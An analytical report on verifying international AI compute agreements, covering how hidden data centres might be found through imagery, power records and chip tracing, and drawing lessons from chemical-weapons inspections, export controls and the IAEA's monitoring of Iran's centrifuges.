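Drones and other aircraft can photograph a building from the side and pick out details a few centimetres across. This clears up some ambiguous satellite images, but the photographs still show only the outside, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect aerial searches to fail at roughly the same site sizes as satellite searches. Governments can also refuse aircraft access to their airspace, and they are the actors most able to run a large secret site. Ground sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery must be close to the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

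Electricity records can also help find hidden data centres. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, whereas a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. An analyst with a utility's records could list every customer with that pattern. Scher and colleagues consider such data less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share with an international body. However, the utility has to cooperate, and in a hostile state it probably would not.

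Too many other electricity customers have the same pattern for it to identify a computing site. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, probably an undercount because their sources omitted company-owned and Chinese sites. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Factories that run continuously also fit the pattern. At 1 MW, so do large hotels and cold-storage warehouses. At 0.1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten find, a computing site is hard to distinguish from millions of mid-size commercial customers.

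Power readings are far more informative once inspectors know where a site is. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to recognise training from a meter at a facility or a rack. About once a second during training, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. It needs a reading at least twice a second, much more often than utilities normally record a customer's use. Inspectors could install such a meter at a declared site, but they could not use the method to search a country's electricity bills.

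### False leads

When targets are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false leads. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Suppose one more site, with 100 H100-equivalents, is breaking an agreement, and analysts have a test that always flags it but also flags 1 per cent of the others. They would have 100 to 300 false leads along with the real one. No method described above comes close to this accuracy for such a small site.

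The general calculation is short. If N innocent sites and h hidden ones exist, and the test flags a fraction f of the innocent and d of the hidden, then the share of flagged sites that are really hidden is

hd / (hd + Nf).

Suppose a test flags every hidden computing site but also flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. With 20,000 innocent sites and one hidden site, 1 in 201 flagged sites is actually hidden. If the test detects only half of hidden sites, that share falls to about 1 in 400. With ten hidden sites and perfect detection, it rises to roughly 1 in 21. A violator who spreads chips across ten sites is therefore easier to catch at one of them, but each discovery exposes only a tenth of the operation.

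At 10 MW the same test would flag between 3 and 13 innocent data centres, which inspectors could visit in a few weeks. Three hundred visits would be much harder to carry out, and almost every one would intrude on a law-abiding business. The visits would still be necessary, because Scher and colleagues would have people physically confirm whether a suspected site contains chips, and how many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) likewise treats satellite and aerial images as most useful when combined with inspections.

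The example understates the analysts' task, because Pilz and Heim counted known data centres, and a hidden site may be in a building that nobody has listed as one, as can happen with a small centrifuge plant. Someone searching by image alone would have to start from buildings in general. Microsoft has mapped building outlines across much of the world, and *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (2026) gives the total as 1.4 billion records. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 14 million false leads across that many buildings. Reducing these to 100 would require a false-alarm rate of one in 14 million.

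A real search would be more selective than this. Analysts could exclude declared sites, concentrate on one country or region, and look first at buildings with a strong electricity supply. A second, independent kind of evidence would shorten the list further. But the smaller the site, the more analysts would have to rely on evidence other than its appearance or power use.

### Tracing chips from sales records

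Searchers could also start with the chips and find out who bought them. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the unit appears to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

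Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not much larger than Colossus 2 is today. The limit is somewhat reassuring about secret frontier projects, but not about capabilities that need less compute, since a million H100-equivalents could fill 100 hidden sites of 10,000 or 10,000 sites of 100.

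Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses accounting to trace chips to their owners and does not try to establish where the hardware is. Its *Methodology* describes how Epoch AI divides estimated sales among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For example, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI starts from that figure when allocating chips among them.

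The unexplained remainder is also sensitive to small errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports an April 2026 correction that removed around 1 million H100-equivalents wrongly included in the "Other" category. The mistake was about as large as the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. A treaty inspectorate with access to manufacturers' order books and serial numbers could produce much better estimates than researchers working from earnings calls.

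By November 2025, Epoch AI had located only about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in specific facilities. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted this figure, and Koopmanschap and Barten use it. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

Most of the other 54 per cent is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage is most thorough in the United States. It says that many data centres below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of compute. Clymer's classifier still worked on sites a tenth of that size, so the gap mainly reflects how much searching a small research group has done. Some large sites are hard to recognise, however. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands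 of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

### Whether the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will be the first of a chip-based regime's three jobs to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls. The other two jobs involve chips the regime already knows about. Inspectors can monitor each chip at a declared site individually, however few chips a violation takes, and in the worst case they can shut the site down. Supply chokepoints let inspectors follow new chips, or let governments halt production. Small secret chip factories might eventually become practical, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the computing sites they supplied.

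This ordering is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the search for hidden sites by how well existing methods perform. For monitoring and chip tracking, they describe an ideal regime, with inspectors, cameras, meters and complete tracking of chips, and treat it as technically sufficient. They do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was running its part honestly, and they set aside legal and commercial obstacles. Any of these problems could make monitoring and chip tracking fail well before sites shrank to 1,000 H100-equivalents.

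Koopmanschap and Barten note that if chip tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards. Inspectors would then be looking for a fixed stock of ageing hardware. But suppose an agreement initially exempted clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents and later had to lower the limit to 100 because algorithms had improved. Inspectors would have to search again, this time for thousands of previously legal clusters too small for images and electricity records to help. An agreement could avoid this by registering every AI chip from the start, whatever the size of the cluster.

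Even a complete register of AI chips would leave out consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators, the specialised chips sold for data centres, and leave open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used for violations. That restriction matters because gaming cards do not use high-bandwidth memory or the advanced packaging that makes accelerators easy to count, and shops have already sold many millions of them to people who never had to register them. Many also lack the built-in security features that some proposals for monitoring individual chips would use.

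Consumer cards are poorly suited to training large models because they have less memory and slower connections, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better hardware and low-communication training to move more work onto them. Running a finished model is easier, and a single card is already enough for some capable open models. If a model with a dangerous capability could run on a single card, searching for hidden sites, tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites would all fail. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to remain useful when AI development is split among small clusters, because very scattered projects would probably need many accomplices. However, one person can run a downloaded model at home without any accomplices.

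## Declarations and routine inspection, from chemical plants to AI developers

About 5,500 industrial sites in 80 countries make or use enough of certain chemicals that their governments must report them under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), relies on these reports and checks a sample of them by visiting around 200 sites a year. Governments could use the same system for AI developers and data centres. It could cover even data centres too small for a satellite to identify, provided that their owners had reported them.

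### A ban based on purpose

The convention uses a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans a thing by its intended use instead of by a fixed list or quantity. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, listed or not, is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty lists some chemicals mainly so that inspectors know what to check. A draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, describes the listed chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures".

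The OPCW applied this rule in 2026, after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a lethal toxin that the treaty does not list. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

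The reference to types and quantities lets inspectors check whether a factory owner has bought far more of an ingredient than his product needs, even though they cannot see what he intends.

### What states declare

The treaty sorts its listed chemicals into three schedules, using criteria that the OPCW sets out in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities, as it does Schedule 3 chemicals.

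States must also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make nothing on the schedules but may be able to make weapons-related material. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (Federation of American Scientists' copy) requires a state to list any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for "PSF chemicals", a treaty category closer to weapons chemistry.

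The site and inspection numbers below come from the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW 2025), and the inspection thresholds come from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Class | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Declarable sites | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Every approved facility | Every approved facility | 28 | 28 | 11 |
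| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 200 tonnes, or 30 for PSF chemicals | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
| Total | | | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

Each state has a national authority that collects figures from companies and passes them on to The Hague. Britain's authority is part of an energy ministry, which describes its work on declarations, inspections and licences in *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. States have 90 days after the end of each year to report past activities. Of the 102 states that reported in 2024, 76 met the deadline.

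When a listed chemical crosses a border, both the exporting and the importing state report it, so the OPCW can compare their reports. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023, or 70 per cent. Most are probably book-keeping differences, but a small diversion would be hard to notice among so many. A register of AI chips that compared sellers' records with buyers' would have the same problem unless both used serial numbers.

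### The chance of catching a violator

Suppose that N declared sites include d violators, and inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one violator is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one violator, this comes to n/N. The OPCW's 200 inspections among 5,072 sites therefore gave a lone violator a 3.9 per cent chance of a visit in 2024. If inspectors drew a new random sample every year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − (1 − 0.039)^10, or about 33 per cent.

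A site's chance of inspection varies greatly by class. A Schedule 2 site had an 18 per cent chance of a visit in 2024, which at the same rate would add up to 87 per cent over ten years. For one of the other chemical production facilities, the figures were 3 per cent and 27 per cent, and inspectors would need 32 years to visit them all once. The OPCW's random selection makes repeat visits less likely, so the chance for a site not yet inspected is a little higher than these figures.

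More money for inspections would help somewhat. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year during the pandemic. The parties have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. The increase would raise the ten-year chance for a lone violator from 33 to 39 per cent.

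A violator who uses several sites runs a much larger risk of inspection. If ten of the other chemical production facilities were breaking the rules, inspectors would have a 27 per cent chance of visiting at least one in a year and 96 per cent over ten years. Routine inspection is therefore better at discouraging a large programme spread across an industry than at finding a single workshop.

These figures are the chances that inspectors visit a plant, and they may visit one that is violating the treaty without noticing anything. Only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 included chemical sampling and analysis. The treaty also gives most plants 120 hours' notice. If inspectors recognised half of the violations at the plants they visited, the ten-year chance of catching a lone violator among the other chemical production facilities would fall from 27 to 14 per cent.

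OPCW inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) judge that strong inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW. The lack of recorded uncertainties is consistent with that, because firms that expect inspectors may behave better, but it could also mean that the inspectors missed something.

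Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so an undeclared site has no chance of a routine visit. Syria declared a chemical arsenal and the OPCW verified its destruction, yet more than 100 other locations may have been involved in the programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request short-notice challenge inspections of suspected sites, but no state has done so.

### How the lists keep up

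In 2019 the parties agreed to change the treaty's lists of chemicals for the first time since it took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Soviet chemists had developed Novichok-type agents decades earlier, but the parties added them only after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, according to the official text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

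The general purpose criterion already covered the new agents, so they were banned throughout the delay. But states did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals until the list changed, which left a gap in verification.

Such a delay would do more damage to a compute threshold. A tonne of a scheduled chemical is as dangerous today as it was in 1997, so the treaty's quantity limits have become outdated only slowly. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, a threshold meant to catch that capability would be about 12 times too high after 27 months. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows officials to update its threshold but gives no formula for automatic updates. A treaty could fix yearly reductions in advance, but estimates of the right yearly reduction range from 1.6-fold to 50-fold, so the parties would also need a quick way to correct the schedule.

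A general purpose criterion for AI would avoid this problem. It might forbid anyone to develop or use AI to design biological weapons, whether the work took a hundred thousand chips or one graphics card. Cheaper training would not make such a rule obsolete.

A rule based on purpose would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. The same model can help with vaccines or weapons, and inspectors would have no equivalent of a chemical stockpile too large for its stated use. Training data sometimes reveals a model's purpose, but a general model learns from nearly everything. Models can also develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. For example, one trained to write software may turn out to be good at breaking into networks. To cover unintended abilities, a treaty would have to ban the abilities themselves, and someone would have to test models for them.

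### Declaring developers, projects and chips

Governments have already tried part of such a system. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, told cloud companies to report clusters that had fast enough links between machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. Ansari takes the order as evidence that officials can run a reporting system based on compute, but says the United States, the European Union and Britain have not built an independent technical way to check what developers report.

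An agreement modelled on the chemical convention would have each government collect declarations from its own companies. Developers would report their large projects, with each project's purpose and expected compute. Data centre owners would report their chips by serial number and location. The rule for other chemical production facilities suggests that a site's duty to declare should depend on what its equipment could do, even if the owner says the site only serves chatbots. It would also make sense to set a lower reporting threshold for sites or projects closer to the banned activity, like the 30-tonne limit for PSF chemicals. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one.

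China has long accepted regular visits by international inspectors to its commercial chemical plants. The OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection there in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But a leading AI laboratory has secrets of much greater military value than most chemical plants do.

With 200 visits a year, inspectors could cover a large share of the biggest data centres. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW, so each would have a 15 to 60 per cent chance of being inspected in a given year. If the agreement had to cover 20,000 sites above 0.1 MW, the chance would drop to 1 per cent.

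Inspectors would also learn less from visiting an AI developer than from visiting a chemical plant, where residues can remain in pipes and drains. Five days' notice gives a developer plenty of time to delete one project's files and start another. Inspectors would need records made while the chips were running, which the owner could not alter afterwards.

### Re-running a sample of the work

One way to check a declaration is to repeat some of the declared computation and see whether it gives the declared result. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and a record of the data used since the last snapshot. It immediately gives the verifier a hash of each, which is a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, so the developer can keep the files secret but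 can't alter them later without the verifier being able to detect it.

Later, the verifier picks a few intervals at random. The developer supplies the starting snapshot and training data for each one, and a trusted computer repeats the training to check whether it reaches the next snapshot. Records invented afterwards would not match the hashes, and records of a different computation should not reproduce the declared results.

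The sampling formula applies here too. If a fraction f of a long record is false, n random checks will find at least one false part with a probability of about 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about 300 checks when 1 per cent of the record is false, and about 3,000 when 0.1 per cent is false. The OPCW spends eight inspector-days on an average visit to one of the other chemical production facilities and could never make that many checks, but computers could do most of this work unattended.

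Repeating a computation does not always give the same numbers, because different chips may round or order the arithmetic differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a cheat may be able to exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem. Ansari classifies the whole approach as still requiring research, because existing versions have no proof of security.

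The two sides must also agree on where to repeat the computation, since neither will put its secrets on the other's computers. Harack and colleagues propose building a data centre that both sides have checked. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply machines it trusts. Both sets of machines repeat the computation, the parties compare the results, and controls on what leaves the machines protect the developer's data. A related essay, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that both sides would need to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect.

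### Monitors on the chips and beside them

A developer could pass all of these tests while using some of its chips for undeclared work, so the verifier has to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three that use hardware and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They think any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone.

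The first hardware layer uses security features built into AI chips to log what the chips run. This layer could reveal the most, but a state would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made, and owners might have to replace their existing chips. Ansari describes a proposed design in which thousands of tiny circuits on a chip count down an allowance as the chip works, then disable the chip unless an authority issues a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but nobody has yet built the design and tested it against physical attack.

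Built-in security features could also help confirm that a chip is still at its declared site. A trusted server sends a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

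Network taps, the second hardware layer, copy data from the cables so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal more than taps on the data centre's connections to the outside world, but they would have to handle far more traffic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of taps on the outside connections would be less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price.

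*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information into or out of an AI cluster. The taps hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a way to limit what a secret project could send out. The verifier picks an output at random and checks whether permitted work on the recorded inputs would have produced it. The more closely permitted work predicts the outputs, the less a secret project could hide in them.

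The third hardware layer is a set of analog sensors, such as power meters, that estimate a site's total computing. The verifier subtracts the declared work, and whatever remains needs an explanation. Owners could add sensors to existing data centres, but the verifier would need a good model of how much power each kind of work should use.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around all three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Ansari reached a similar view after rating 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring and physical inspection are ready now. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals most needs, including compute meters on chips, proof of how a model was trained and built-in enforcement, are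 the least mature.

Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, so work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments could impose such features on manufacturers while chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Taps and sensors could arrive sooner because they do not need new chips, but Cankaya presents the tap-based system as a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

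### When a violation needs only a few chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argued that inspectors could monitor known chips even if a violation required only a few of them. Their argument holds if each chip has a meter that reliably records everything it does, but it holds less well for the methods that could be ready first. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to oversee thousands of chips running for months.

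Power accounting has the most obvious difficulty, because a small measurement error could hide an illegal training run. A site with 10,000 H100s, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, performs about 10^25 operations in a month. MIRI's proposed ban on training starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of that output, so a verifier who underestimated the site's output by 10 per cent could miss a run that size. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, training an equally capable model two years later would take only about 1 per cent of the site's monthly output. The verifier would need much more precise sensors to detect it.

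Limits on outgoing data also become less effective as models shrink. Suppose a verifier could guarantee that no more than 1,000 bytes a second left a data centre unexplained. At that rate and two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take 63 years to smuggle out, but one with four billion would take about three months. Someone could also carry either model out on a drive, so the scheme needs guards and searches.

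Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and concludes that monitors need only show evidence of tampering. The argument is weaker if 240 chips are enough, because a state might alter that many by hand. Inspectors who opened a small random sample at a large site would probably miss the altered chips, so they would have to check the seals on every chip or rely on meters that reported tampering automatically.

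More random checks on declared work would compensate for some of this and would mostly require extra computing time. They would not cover undeclared chips, including the gaming cards already in private hands. A ban based on purpose would still make it illegal to use those cards for a weapons project, so a state could prosecute the owner if a witness or leaked file exposed the work.

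## Controls on precursors, centrifuges and chips

An owner who declares nothing still has to acquire equipment and materials. For forty years governments have tried to catch or delay weapons programmes at this stage. They list the items a programme needs, require licences to export them, and watch for orders that make no sense. Under the strictest controls, inspectors count each item as it leaves the factory.

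Refusing a licence may stop or slow a programme. Even when it does neither, the attempt to buy is evidence of the programme, and a government can learn of it long before anyone finds the facility. The evidence is stronger when the item has few other buyers. Hardly anyone outside the uranium enrichment industry needs thousands of centrifuge rotors, whereas an order for 240 AI chips could come from a university, a bank or a start-up.

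### Chemical precursors

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iranian soldiers had suffered chemical attacks in the war with Iraq. Iraq had bought much of its equipment and many of its precursors, the ingredients used to make the finished chemicals, from Western companies through ordinary trade. Several governments tightened their export rules in response, but the rules differed, so when one country refused an order, Iraq's buyers could place it in another. Australia proposed a common approach, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries and the European Union.

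The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agree on common lists of precursors, chemical plant equipment and, since the early 1990s, biological agents and equipment, and each member enforces the lists through its own law. A company applies for a licence to export a listed item, and officials consider the buyer and whether the quantity fits the stated use. If they refuse, they tell the other members, who are expected to consult them before approving essentially the same sale. Under a catch-all rule, an exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or its government has warned it, that the item may go to a weapons programme. Like the general purpose criterion, this rule depends on intended use, so it does not go out of date when the lists do.

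Early enforcement was poor. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of a mustard gas precursor and continued until 1988, three years after the group first met. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that British companies had sold chemicals to Syria in the 1980s, which Syria probably used to make nerve agents. Some exports still evaded the controls much later. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of shipping chemicals to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the required licences.

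Export licences also don't cover domestic purchases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought its chemicals inside Japan through front companies. Japan was a member of the Australia Group, but its export controls didn't apply because the chemicals hadn't crossed a border. An AI agreement that relied on export controls would have the same gap, since American and Chinese developers can buy chips from companies in their own countries.

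It is harder to say what the group prevented, because a buyer who is refused may give up or may go elsewhere more quietly. Iraq worked hard in the later 1980s to make its own precursors, which suggests that buying them had become difficult. Its response also shows the limit of controlling precursors. Each one is made from more common chemicals, and a list that followed these back more than a step or two would cover much of the chemical industry.

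### Why enrichment plants are hard to find

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent. Engineers measure the effort of raising this share in separative work units. Producing enough material for one weapon from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units.

Older centrifuge plants use roughly 100 to 200 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work. A plant doing 5,000 units a year would draw an average of 57 to 114 kilowatts, about the same as the site with 100 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten could not distinguish from an ordinary business. The centrifuges give off little heat and fit in modest halls. The gaseous diffusion plants of the Cold War, which also enriched uranium, needed more than ten times as much electricity per unit and were among the largest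 industrial buildings in the world.

Iran built two such plants in secret. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced that there was a hidden nuclear site near Natanz, which Western intelligence agencies were probably already watching. Later that year, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used commercial satellite images to identify the site as a likely centrifuge plant. Natanz was easy to see once someone knew where to look, because Iran was digging halls there for about 50,000 centrifuges. The second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom and had room for only about 3,000. In September 2009, Iran wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about Fordow, apparently after learning that the American, British and French leaders knew about it. Those leaders revealed it publicly a few days later. Neither routine inspections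 nor electricity records had exposed either plant.

### The Khan network

Because centrifuge plants are hard to detect, governments have paid close attention to the trade in parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers back to Pakistan and used both to build the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

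A simple centrifuge has around a hundred parts, most of which look unremarkable on their own. Khan's associates ordered them from workshops in several countries and shipped them through front companies in Dubai. Some of the workshops did not know what they were making. One factory was in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the nuclear counterpart of the Australia Group. An exporter there could make and ship parts that would have needed a licence in Germany.

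In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to the port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Libya, which had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since the spring, renounced its weapons programmes that December. But the searchers had missed a container, which the Libyans themselves reported after it arrived in March 2004.

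The seizure depended on intelligence from inside the network. No licensing office had connected the orders; each had seen at most a few harmless-looking parts. The IAEA later set up a small unit to collect companies' reports of suspicious enquiries, so that somebody would see enquiries from several countries together.

### Kemp's argument that supply controls decay

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that a determined state does not need a supplier like A. Q. Khan. He examined the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may be able to build simple centrifuges without foreign help.

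His argument starts from the difference between a good centrifuge and an adequate one. Export lists concentrate on special steels, carbon fibre and precision machine tools, which let a rotor spin faster and do more work. A state making fuel for power stations needs efficient machines to compete on price, but one that wants only a few weapons can build a larger number of poor machines. The basic design dates from the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and one of its inventors, Gernot Zippe, reproduced it at the University of Virginia in about two years with a very small team. Ordinary workshops have improved a great deal since then, so each decade more countries can build one. Controls still catch states that buy parts abroad, but a state that makes everything at home places no unusual orders to detect.

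The physicist Robert Rosner describes the same process in the preface to Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016). Capabilities once rare enough to control become too common to control. His main example is computing, since a cheap laptop now far outperforms the machines of the Manhattan Project.

The states that did buy abroad make Kemp's case look less clear. Libya bought essentially a complete programme and never enriched uranium on a useful scale. Iran acquired its first designs in 1987 and did not announce any enriched uranium until 2006. Skilled people and competent management seem to matter at least as much as parts, and a supply list cannot cover either. Still, slow progress is different from prevention, and Kemp concluded that policy should pay more attention to why states want weapons. Rosner observes that there have been very few major violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation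 Treaty. This is consistent with Kemp's conclusion, because many more countries could probably have built centrifuges than have tried.

### Counting rotors in Iran

By 2015 Iran could make its own centrifuges, so export controls alone could no longer limit how many it had. The nuclear deal it signed that year with six world powers therefore put inspectors in the centrifuge factories. The deal was meant to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon, at a year or more.

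The centrifuge parts that received special attention were the rotor tube, which is the cylinder that spins, and the bellows, which are flexible joints that connect the tube's sections in some designs. Both are hard to make and have few other uses. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so an inspector who knows how many rotors a country has made also knows the largest number of centrifuges it can have, including any in a plant nobody has found. Verifiers could count high-bandwidth memory in the same way to calculate the largest number of AI chips a country can have.

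The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes continuous monitoring, with surveillance of the places where rotor tubes and bellows were made and of the equipment used to make them. Without surveillance of the equipment, a state could have moved it to another building and started a second production line undetected.

The deal also created a single procurement channel. Any company that wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear or dual-use goods needed approval through the UN Security Council, after a working group of the deal's members had reviewed the sale. Officials no longer had to guess whether an order for listed vacuum pumps was innocent, because ordering listed goods outside the channel was a violation whatever their purpose.

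The arrangement worked while Iran took part. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in steps. Iran stopped implementing them entirely on 23 February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment. The IAEA says that it lost "continuity of knowledge" (an unbroken record from one count to the next) about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that it cannot restore this record. If inspectors returned, they could count rotors made from then on, but they would have to take Iran's word for how many it made while they were away.

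The damage was easy to overlook because other inspections continued. Shortly before the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, the IAEA confirmed that all of Iran's known enrichment was still under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June, and the three declared plants held over 20,000 centrifuges. But nobody had verified centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker) had already warned in November 2021 that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving equipment to undeclared sites.

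### The IAEA's position in late 2026

After the strikes the IAEA lost access to the enrichment plants as well. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran is still making them. The agency also cannot say where the enriched uranium is. Just before the strikes Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent.

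Uranium enriched to 60 per cent makes a hidden plant easier to build. It has already had about 99 per cent of the separation work that weapons-grade material requires, so a violator who starts with it needs far fewer centrifuges than one who starts with natural uranium. An error of a few hundred in a count of centrifuge rotors would have been acceptable in 2016 but is too large now. Better algorithms similarly reduce the number of AI chips a violator needs, so chip counts also have to become more accurate.

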